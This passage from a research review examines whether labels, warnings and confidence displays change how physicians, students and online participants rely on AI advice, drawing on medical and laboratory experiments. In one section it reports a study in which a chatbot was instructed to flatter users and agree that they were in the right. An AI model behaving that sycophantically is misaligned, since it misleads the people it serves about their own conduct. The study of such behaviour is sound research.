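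In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and three co-researchers tested how jurors might judge a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. US adults who read about such a case sided with the patient more often when an AI had found the abnormality than when the radiologist had worked without AI. When the AI had also missed it, the radiologist gained no clear protection.

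These participants read a short description and did not deliberate as a jury or hear experts argue over the AI's reliability. They also knew that the abnormality was real, while the radiologist in the story had to decide without knowing that, perhaps after seeing the same software raise many false alarms. Still, the result suggests that a physician has some reason to fear overruling an AI, whatever its label. An "advisory only" label leaves the decision to her, but a patient's lawyer can still use the advice she rejected as evidence against her.

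### Software that may only raise an alert

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limits some imaging software to triage and notification, a narrower role than giving advice on a diagnosis. It created this category in 2018 when it authorised ContaCT, which checks brain scans for signs of a blocked artery. Software in this category may alert a specialist that an urgent-looking scan is waiting, or move that scan up the queue. It may not mark a location on the original image or remove any scan from the queue. The usual reading process remains the default for every patient. Separate FDA categories cover software that marks suspicious areas and software that helps to characterise them.

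Suppose a scan is fourteenth in a radiologist's queue and the software flags a possible bleed, moving it to the top. If there is no bleed, thirteen other patients wait a few minutes longer while the radiologist reads the whole scan and finds nothing. If the software misses a bleed, the scan keeps its place and the radiologist still reads all of it in turn.

Notification can be useful even if nobody uses the software's opinion in the diagnosis. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 243 patients at four stroke centres, in which automated detection of blocked arteries, combined with secure group messaging, led to clot-removal treatment starting about 11 minutes sooner. The trial was designed to measure speed, not how well patients recovered.

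Notification-only status, like the words "for analyst guidance only" in the security example, limits what people may use the output for. But the FDA's limits also restrict what the software does, so they don't depend entirely on the reader's restraint. They cannot prevent anchoring, however. A radiologist who opens a scan from the top of the list knows the software flagged it, and may look harder for a bleed or be slower to conclude there is none.

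### What physicians hear about the adviser

Elnaeem's 2026 review, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, states that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. If true, this would be direct evidence that a warning can fail. But the chest X-ray experiment in the review's reference list, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), doesn't support the claim, because the instructions to participants described the AI as "well-trained" and its performance as "on par with experts in the field".

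Gaube and colleagues tested the "AI-generated" part of a label. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a proposed diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist with the same standard of performance.

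Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but the supposed source made no significant difference to how accurately they or the other physicians diagnosed cases. When the advice was wrong, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians got both diagnoses wrong, while 28% of radiologists and 17% of the others rejected the advice both times. A source label can therefore lower physicians' stated opinion of a finding without making them less likely to follow it.

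Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, came closer to the test that Elnaeem describes. They primed radiologists to hold different attitudes towards an AI, including a negative one, before showing them right and wrong suggestions on mammograms. The priming had little effect, and radiologists still followed both kinds of suggestion. This is better evidence than the chest X-ray study that general scepticism does little to stop people following a specific suggestion, although instilling a negative attitude is not the same as stating an error rate.

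An introduction to the system may also have little effect. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, the type of introductory tutorial made no significant difference to how radiologists assessed lung nodules on CT scans. After seeing the AI's output, they changed their estimate of the chance of cancer in just 32 of 140 assessments and their follow-up advice in 12, so the study could have detected only a fairly large effect.

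Explanations of a particular output have also shown little benefit. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. They were right 61.7% of the time with a systematically biased AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

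### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Physicians rejected most of the AI's bad advice in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each visited six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A mannequin played the patient and a researcher played the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the AI's recommended doses, and could then revise their own. They also said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

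All the participants had heard that the AI had done well on past data but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively, on new patients as they came in. This is much like an "unconfirmed" label, with the advantage of specifying what kind of confirmation was missing.

The physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The study's summary gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases in which physicians asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The colleague would probably have rejected the advice, but the simulation did not include the colleague's decision.

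Every physician heard the same description, so the study can't show whether it made them more careful. Other features of the experiment probably helped them stop unsafe doses. The physicians had examined the patient and chosen a dose before they saw the AI's answer. The unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have led physicians to stop them more often than they would in practice. Being asked whether to stop a recommendation may also have prompted physicians to look for a reason to do so.

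The 29% of safe recommendations that physicians stopped also matters, because most recommendations from a usable system would be safe. If 5 in every 100 were unsafe, physicians who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about 4 of those 5, along with about 28 of the 95 safe ones. Stopping a safe dose is not always a mistake, since physicians disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, but it loses any benefit the AI could have provided.

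The physicians could tell safe from unsafe advice, but their weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two. A physician can refuse to let a machine give an extreme dose and still move her own dose partway towards it. A study that recorded only changes in the physicians' doses would have missed the difference in which doses they would let the machine give.

Half of the physicians provided usable eye-tracking data. They looked more at the AI's screen after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but did not look more at its explanations or at the patient's chart and monitor. They seem to have recognised an unsafe dose mainly by comparing it with their own earlier judgment.

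### Errors in language-model advice and ways to reduce their effect

Chatbots pose a different problem because they often give a whole diagnostic argument instead of a category or a dose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions for three of the six cases.

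Physicians whose AI advice contained errors reasoned significantly less accurately than those whose advice was error-free. Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports that the error-free group scored 84.9% and that the errors lowered scores by 14 percentage points. The errors affected physicians even though they had all taken the training course, but without an untrained group the trial can't show whether the training helped. Both groups had access to the AI, so the difference reflects the quality of the advice and doesn't show that physicians would have done better without a chatbot.

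Physicians can also underuse a model's good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to the model helped so little. Some physicians may have asked it poor questions, and others may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A label that encouraged more doubt would lead the second group to dismiss even more correct suggestions.

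Physicians may not discover an AI's errors even when they see what happens to every patient. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had classified as highly or less sensitive to a new drug. The classification was meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians learned each outcome immediately, but still rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

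The physicians' own decisions helped make the AI look right. They treated 89% of the patients in the "highly sensitive" group and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, simply because more of the first group received the drug. To find the error, a physician would have had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. She would not have learned to do this from an advisory label that read only "may be wrong."

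Researchers have started to test cues that might reduce these errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases. It tests a nudge, a prompt meant to influence a decision without restricting it. The nudge is intended to make physicians scrutinise recommendations in proportion to how likely they are to be wrong, which is harder than making them warier of every recommendation.

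The order in which physicians see information may matter as well as the wording. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first, and that the effect was particularly strong in physicians who saw a language model's explanation first. A hospital could hide the AI's answer until the physician has entered her own diagnosis. This would add time to every case, including the many in which the AI is right, but it would also record her unaided judgment.

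## Experiments that attach a warning to AI advice

Few of the medical experiments varied the warning. Psychologists and computer scientists have done so with students and online volunteers, showing everyone the same AI output and randomly choosing who also sees a warning.

### A biased AI and an easy diagnosis

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants played clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour showed whether the patient was ill. The colour that indicated illness varied between participants. Everyone practised until they could apply the rule.

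Participants then classified 60 samples with the help of a supposed AI, whose answer, "positive" or "negative", appeared above each sample. The AI was right about 50 samples and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same mix of colours. In the first experiment the mix was 40% dark cells to 60% light, and in the other two it was the reverse. The errors all came after the first ten samples, so the AI began with a run of correct answers, as in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Afterwards, participants classified 25 more samples without the AI. Five of these had the mix that the AI had got wrong, to test whether participants had learned to repeat its mistake.

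In the first experiment, 175 students read a short introduction to the AI before they started. One group also read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The two figures are equivalent and rounded, since the AI was wrong 16.7% of the time. The students saw this information once, not beside every recommendation.

The table shows how often people in all three experiments misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

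| Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| **Experiment 3** | | |
| General warning | 32% | 15% |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

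In the first experiment, students given the "20% wrong" warning made fewer than half as many errors as students given no figure, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that comparison suggests. A student's group accounted for about 4% of the variation in error rates (a partial eta squared of 0.043). The two groups differed significantly only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, when the students given no figure had begun to follow the AI more and the warned students had not. Once the AI was off, no two groups differed significantly.

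Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy. Their results only weakly support this, because the students told "80% correct" did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. They also describe earlier experiments by Kim and Song, in which people were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations after seeing an accuracy or error figure than after seeing none. Which figure they saw made no difference, so giving people any figure may matter more than how it is worded.

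The figure doesn't seem to have worked by correcting overestimates of the AI's accuracy. At the end, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those given no figure had followed the most wrong advice, but their average estimate, 22.3%, was the closest to the truth. Students told "20% wrong" estimated 27.3%, and those told "80% correct" estimated 35%. The students with no figure may have recognized the error rate too late for it to help, whereas a student who has read about errors has a reason to check the first few recommendations, before the AI has made a visible mistake.

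### The same general warning, tested twice

The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, replaced the figure with a general statement. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error, and half also read that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. This warning is close in meaning to an "unverified" or "may be wrong" label. The warned group made significantly fewer errors across the two phases (p = 0.005), and the effect was about as large as in the first experiment (partial eta squared of 0.039).

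The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new people and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI. This group misclassified 4% of the critical samples in the first phase, so the right answer was easy to see without help. People who had the AI misclassified 32% of these samples if they had read the warning and 35% if they had not, a difference that was not significant.

The same warning cut errors by about 13 percentage points in the second experiment but by only three in the third. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 22 points for the reduction in the second experiment. The interval for the third runs from a reduction of 15 points to an increase of 9. The intervals overlap a good deal, so chance could explain the difference. Combining the two experiments gives a reduction of about 9 points, from an error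 rate of roughly 32% to 23%. That is a worthwhile benefit, but it removes only about a third of the harm the AI did.

The warning may help more with decisions people later make without the AI. After the AI was switched off in the third experiment, unwarned people still made significantly more errors than people who had never had it, while warned people did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning stopped people from adopting the AI's bias, but the direct comparison between warned and unwarned people was not significant. The benefit is probably real, though, because warned people made fewer errors on their own in all three experiments (7% against 19%, 14% against 28% and 15% against 24%). It did not clearly extend to new, ambiguous samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the first two experiments, warned people classified these in the direction of the AI's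 bias about as often as unwarned people did.

The first experiment shows no sign that the warnings also made people reject good advice. No group misclassified more than 7% of any type of sample that the AI got right. But this task could hardly have revealed underreliance, because a participant who ignored every recommendation would still have classified nearly all the samples correctly.

### A disclaimer on harder questions

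Participants had more to lose by ignoring the AI in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, the source of the chickpea example. The researchers gave 400 crowdworkers two logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a US entrance exam, and photographs of two jars of beans to count by eye. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad. The logic questions had five options, and participants got only 36% right on their own, so correct advice could improve their answers.

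A control group saw plain advice with a short explanation. A second group saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer: "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The disclaimer also said that the AI might not know the full context. Its wording was the same for good and bad advice.

For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability when generating them, using pink for those below about 61% and red for those below about 37%. A fourth group got an implicit answer, which argued for an option without naming it. For the jars, it left out the last step of the calculation.

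These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last column is the gap between the rates at which people followed right and wrong advice.

| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 27 points |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 14 points |
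| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 21 points |

People who saw the disclaimer rejected more wrong advice and followed slightly more right advice. A general increase in suspicion would not produce both changes. Neither change was significant on its own (p = 0.05 and p = 0.2), but Bo and colleagues' combined measure rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). It divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice.

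That p-value is weak evidence because the researchers made 36 comparisons of this kind across the two tasks and, following the plan they had registered in advance, did not correct for the number. About two comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance even if none of the changes to the advice had any effect. People who saw the disclaimer also did not give significantly more accurate final answers than the control group.

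With highlighting or an implicit answer, people rejected significantly more wrong advice. They also followed less of the right advice, by 14 and 8 points respectively, though these drops could be due to chance.

The disclaimer's results for the jars look more like general caution. Participants could move part of the way towards the advice, so Bo and colleagues counted reliance at several cut-offs of the weight of advice. If reliance means moving more than halfway, the disclaimer raised the share of bad advice that people rejected from 39% to 47%, and lowered the share of good advice that they followed from 80% to 74%. Neither change was significant, but the average weight of advice did fall significantly. The implicit answer had a larger effect. People rejected 55% of the bad advice but followed only 45% of the good, which means they followed good and bad advice equally often.

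A ratio can make this kind of caution look like better judgment. When reliance is defined as adopting the advice almost completely, the disclaimer raised Bo and colleagues' ratio of good to bad advice followed from 1.45 to 1.91, but the gap between the two rates grew only from 15 to 18 percentage points. The ratio rose mainly because people followed less advice of both kinds.

### Why people relied less without relying better

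A warning to check advice does little for people who cannot check it. Many of the beans in the photographs were hidden behind others, and the researchers asked participants not to consult outside sources. Participants who took the disclaimer seriously could do little except adjust their estimates less towards the AI's number. A logic question, however, contains everything needed to test the proposed answer, so participants could reread the passage and look for a flaw.

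This may explain why the disclaimer seemed to improve judgment in one task but not the other. But people who saw the disclaimer spent little more time on the advice than people who didn't, so they can't have done much extra checking. They may have read the advice more critically in about the same time, or the result for the logic questions may be due to chance.

Effort also affects whether people use the advice. With the implicit answer, people had to finish the calculation themselves before they knew what the AI was recommending. For the jars, the time they spent on the advice relative to their own first attempt nearly doubled. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people decided the advice wasn't worth the trouble. This reduces reliance on bad advice, but people have to decide whether to do the work before they know if the advice is good.

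Participants could not use their own confidence as a guide either. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer helped somewhat, as it was the only version in which people who followed wrong advice gained significantly less confidence than people who followed right advice.

As in the invented example of 100 cases, reducing reliance helps only if the AI is weak enough. In the jar task, with the halfway cut-off, the disclaimer lowered the share of correct decisions about whether to follow the advice by 6 points when the advice was good and raised it by 8 points when the advice was bad. If those effects stayed the same for any AI, the disclaimer would increase correct decisions overall only when the advice was good in fewer than 57% of disagreements.

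### Labels that only name the source

The mildest labels only identify something as AI-generated. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such a label on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model and others that it was a human policy expert. They told the rest nothing about the author.

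The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but it did not significantly change their support. Support was an estimated 0.11 points higher with the label than without it (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label could therefore have removed at most about a sixth of the messages' effect, and probably removed less.

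Readers had no particular reason to treat this label as a warning. The word "expert" was a recommendation, and people who saw the AI label did not judge the messages to be significantly less accurate. The study shows that naming AI as the source doesn't by itself weaken an argument, but it provides less evidence about wording that casts doubt on the source.

A plainer label did lower readers' opinion of a text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment in which a random sample of 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For about half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in learning more about the policy. The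 label made almost no difference to their support for the policy (0.02 points, p = 0.62).

Wang and colleagues asked about support only after people had read the article, and every participant read a version of it. Their result therefore doesn't prove that the article kept its influence while losing credibility. The article may have changed nobody's mind, in which case there was no influence for a label to reduce. Gallegos and colleagues measured support before and after, so their study is the better test of persuasion.

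### Lower trust, similar influence

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested an explicit warning and measured both trust and influence. Sycophantic AI tends to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified.

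A banner stayed above the chat throughout, except in a control group, which saw none. One version said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. Another warned that the chatbot might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong. The longest version added that such behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The other two lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their ratings of its objectivity and their wish to use it again. Neither significantly changed how far people thought they had been in the right, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends. People who saw either of these two banners felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot as people who saw no banner.

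| Change compared with no banner, in standard deviations | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. Even the largest drop in trust was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. With a drop of that size, about 57% of unwarned people would trust the chatbot more than the average warned person did. The estimated drop in people's belief that they were in the right (0.08 to 0.09) was also not much smaller than the significant drop in their trust in the chatbot's performance (0.11).

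The researchers had also decided in advance to conclude that a warning had no meaningful effect on influence only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. Only one of the four results for the two sycophancy warnings met this standard: the effect of the longest banner on the intention to repair the relationship. For the belief that one was in the right, the intervals include improvements of 0.19 and 0.20. The experiment therefore rules out a large protective effect but not a small one. Because everyone talked to the same flattering chatbot, it also can't show what share of the chatbot's influence such an improvement would remove.

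*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle false AI answers, describes a similar result for factual claims. Spearing and colleagues warned people about AI as a source of information. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

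One reason may be that trust questions measure people's opinion of the system, while influence depends on whether a particular answer convinces them. A man who has just argued with his sister can agree that chatbots flatter people and still find this chatbot's account of the argument convincing. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people tend to think a bias affects others more than themselves, and that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the banners did not reduce.

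In all three of Vicente and Matute's experiments, however, people who followed more of the AI's wrong advice also reported more trust in medical AI, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.42. This doesn't show that lowering people's trust would reduce the AI's influence on them, because they rated their trust at the end. Those who had followed the AI's advice may have reported more trust partly because they had followed it. A survey in which reviewers express more scepticism is therefore poor evidence that a label will change their decisions.

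### Error rates and blanket discounts

One interpretation of these experiments is that warnings work if they state an error rate. The best argument for it is that the right response to a warning depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. If an AI is wrong 20% of the time, someone who can classify 96% of tissue samples correctly should overrule it whenever they disagree, while someone who gets 36% of logic questions right should usually defer to it. Both people can compare a stated error rate of 20% with their own record, whereas a warning that the AI "may be wrong" pushes both towards caution.

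The experiments don't establish that people use the number in this way. Vicente and Matute's general warning, which gave no number, reduced errors by about 13 points in their second experiment, close to the 16 points for "20% wrong" in their first. The two experiments used different populations and neither compared the two warnings directly, so they don't show which works better. None of the experiments varied the AI's true error rate. Showing that people respond to the number would require evidence that they follow an AI labelled "5% wrong" more readily than one labelled "40% wrong", and that this improves their decisions.

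An average can also hide the most useful information, which is where the AI fails. Vicente and Matute's AI was wrong about every sample with one mix of colours and right about all the rest. A warning that identified the mix would have let people reject the ten bad recommendations and keep the fifty good ones. Blanchard and colleagues report that, in tests by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three tasks. Blanchard and colleagues consider such targeted information more promising than general warnings, which had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies they reviewed, but they caution that the evidence is limited.

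The opposite interpretation is that warnings only make people follow less advice, whether it is right or wrong. The results for the jars of beans fit this blanket discount well. So does an experiment by Gaba and colleagues, described by Vicente and Matute, in which people were less likely to trust a fair AI model when it came with a warning about bias. The tissue-sample experiments can't settle the matter, because the task was so easy that a blanket discount would look the same as good judgment. The main evidence against a blanket discount is that people given the disclaimer on the logic questions seem to have followed more right advice and less wrong advice. That result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. For now, a blanket discount is the safer prediction wherever reviewers have no practical way to check the finding.

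### Students and crowdworkers in a single session

Most of the participants were students, crowdworkers or members of the public, and none of these experiments tested reviewers doing their own jobs. The closest was a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues also describe. Medical students used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning, and the standard warning that it can make mistakes did not change how much they followed its advice.

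Professionals might respond differently from crowdworkers. An experienced reviewer has the knowledge to check a finding, so a reminder to check could help her more. She may also know from experience how often the system is right, in which case a general warning adds nothing. And she is accountable for her mistakes, while Bo and colleagues' participants had at most a 26-cent bonus at stake.

Warnings also had some advantages in the experiments that they would lack at work. Bo and colleagues made everyone commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably reduced overreliance in every group. They acknowledge that participants may have guessed that the study was about reliance and become more careful. The warnings were also new to participants. Vicente and Matute's task took about 14 minutes, and Bo and colleagues' participants saw the disclaimer on four pieces of advice. Bo and colleagues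 expect people to get used to a fixed disclaimer, so they think it would work best for new or occasional users. They suggest varying the wording, or showing the disclaimer only when errors are especially likely.

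## Experiments that show how confident the AI is

A confidence display, unlike a disclaimer, changes from one output to the next. If a phishing detector shows 95% beside one verdict and 70% beside another, the analyst knows which to examine first, provided the figures reflect how often the detector is right.

### When the figures help

Suppose the detector flags 100 emails as malicious and is right about 90 of them. The analyst has time to examine 20 properly and will find any mistake among those. If all 100 carry the same "unverified" label, the label doesn't help her choose which 20 to examine, and a random 20 will contain two of the ten mistakes on average.

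Suppose the detector shows 95% for 80 of the emails and 70% for the other 20, and she examines those 20. The number of mistakes she catches depends on how the figures relate to the detector's accuracy.

| Figures | Mistakes among the 80 emails at 95% (missed) | Mistakes among the 20 emails at 70% (caught) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 4 | 6 |
| Unrelated to accuracy | 8 | 2 |
| Misleading | 10 | 0 |

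She catches three times as many mistakes with calibrated confidence figures as with the fixed "advisory only" label. Confidence figures unrelated to accuracy are no better than the label, and may be worse if they make her feel safe about the other 80 emails.

Slightly miscalibrated figures can still help her choose which emails to examine. If the detector showed 99% and 90% for the same two groups, it would be overconfident about both, but she would still examine the right 20. The overconfidence would matter when she decided whether to examine any at all, because a verdict at 90% may look safe enough to skip. A detector that showed 90% beside all 100 emails would be perfectly calibrated but, like a fixed label, wouldn't help her choose among them.

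People can learn to correct for an AI that overstates or understates its confidence if they find out quickly when it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI had picked the more common colour in a one-second animation of dots. The colours were equally common, so people could rely only on the AI's stated confidence and the feedback they got after each answer. In the last ten rounds, they judged correctly 86% of the time with an unbiased AI, 87% with an overconfident one and 88% with an underconfident one. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, they judged correctly only 69% of the time, and 44% of them barely learned the pattern.

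The confidence figures in this experiment were unusually informative, since an ideal reader could have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

### Fact-checking with a calibrated probability

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested a calibrated display on a much larger scale. They asked Americans recruited online to decide whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% were. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, had scored every statement, and the researchers grouped statements with similar scores. For each statement, participants saw the share of statements in its group that were true, presented as the AI's probability. The instructions explained that the AI was calibrated, and a quiz checked that participants had understood.

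Participants could search the web before setting a slider to their own probability, and they learned the right answer afterwards. They earned 35 cents for each statement they classified correctly, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability that the statement was true. They classified 73.5% of the statements correctly. Following the AI every time would have given 73.3%, but whether people did better than the AI depended heavily on how confident it was. When it gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. At 24%, for example, calling the statement false would be right 76% of the time, while people were right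 about 73% of the time.

### Choosing which cases to leave to people

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to decide which statements people should judge. If the AI gives a statement probability *x* of being true, a computer that decides alone picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). People who see *x* judge a share *V*(*x*) of such statements correctly. The rule assigns people the statements for which *V*(*x*) is higher than max(*x*, 1 − *x*) and leaves the rest to the computer. To apply it, a designer needs to measure how accurate people are at each probability but doesn't need to know why they are that accurate.

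The same curve can be used to decide how much information to show. Suppose the system had equal numbers of statements with probabilities of 24% and 81%, and displayed their average, about 52%, for all of them. People would get between 62% and 64% right, compared with about 76% if they saw the separate figures. Because the measured curve was roughly U-shaped, averaging the figures lowers accuracy, and the best policy is to show people the exact probability for every statement they judge.

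In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies:

| Policy | Correct |
|---|---|
| People judge everything, with no AI probability for the statement | 68.9% |
| People judge everything and see the exact probability | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| Computer judges confident cases; people judge the rest without individual probabilities | 74.7% |
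| Computer judges confident cases; people judge the rest with exact probabilities | 74.9% |

The display raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when people had to make every decision. Leaving the confident cases to the AI raised it by another 2.6 points. This combination was also 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so people contributed something. Showing them the AI's probability for the uncertain cases made no significant difference, since a figure near 50% adds little to what they already know.

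The predictions from the first stage came within 1.6 points of the results for all five policies. The largest error was for people without the AI's probabilities. They did better than predicted, probably because statements the AI is confident about are also a little easier for people.

The method assumes that people respond to the probability and not to how the system words it. Agarwal and colleagues presented every signal as a percentage to keep wording out of the experiment, including in the three-level version that resembles a traffic light. Their results therefore support showing calibrated probabilities instead of nothing, but can't show whether a word such as "unverified" has any effect.

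The policy would change with a better AI. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. The model alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. People who saw its probabilities and judged every statement themselves would be right only an estimated 83.0% of the time, because they would overrule the model too often. The best combination of people and AI would reach 86.7%, with people judging only 13.9% of the statements. This calculation assumes that people would treat a 95% probability from the newer model as they treated one from GPT-4o.

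The case for letting a computer make the decisions it is confident about is weaker in many places that use advisory labels. A fact-checker's mistakes all count equally in this experiment, but a hospital may consider a missed heart attack far worse than a false alarm. Some organisations also require a person to make every decision, so for them the relevant comparison is between the first three policies in the table.

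### How people can check less and still overrule the AI

When people saw the AI's probability, they used outside sources for 63.0% of statements and spent 44.6 seconds on each, compared with 69.4% and 48.3 seconds when they didn't see it. Most of this drop came from statements the AI was confident about. Seeing a probability above 75% reduced the time spent by 7 seconds, compared with only 1 second for a probability between 25% and 75%.

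People who check less because the AI is confident do not necessarily follow it more readily, because how much evidence they gather is separate from how much weight they give the AI's answer. For example, someone who sees a probability of 95% may glance at the search results for ten seconds, misread a date, and reject the AI's answer because of that mistake. She has made less effort than usual and has also given the AI too little weight.

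In an analysis they had not preregistered, Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight but were far too sure of their own evidence. Statements that participants called definitely true were false 16% of the time, and those they called definitely false were true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the slight underweighting of the AI that remained would raise it by 0.1 points.

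The loss of effort also did little harm overall. The researchers estimate that it lowered the accuracy of people's own evidence by 0.1 points across all statements, but by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated as probably false.

Professionals may make a different mistake. Agarwal and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study in which radiologists judged their own evidence roughly correctly but gave the AI far too little weight. Suppose that true and false answers are equally common, the AI gives a probability of 90%, and a person's independent evidence suggests 30%. She should multiply the odds, 9 to 1 and 3 to 7, to get about 3.9 to 1, or 79%. Using the weights fitted to the online participants, she would arrive at 60%. Using those fitted to the radiologists, she would arrive at 46% and reject the AI's answer.

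A label that casts doubt on the AI would push both groups in the wrong direction here. The online participants might benefit more from a reminder of how often their own confident answers are wrong.

### Doubt expressed in words

Chatbots can also express doubt in the answer itself. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions. A fictional AI search engine answered four correctly and four wrongly. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third group saw the answers without these phrases, and a fourth had no AI.

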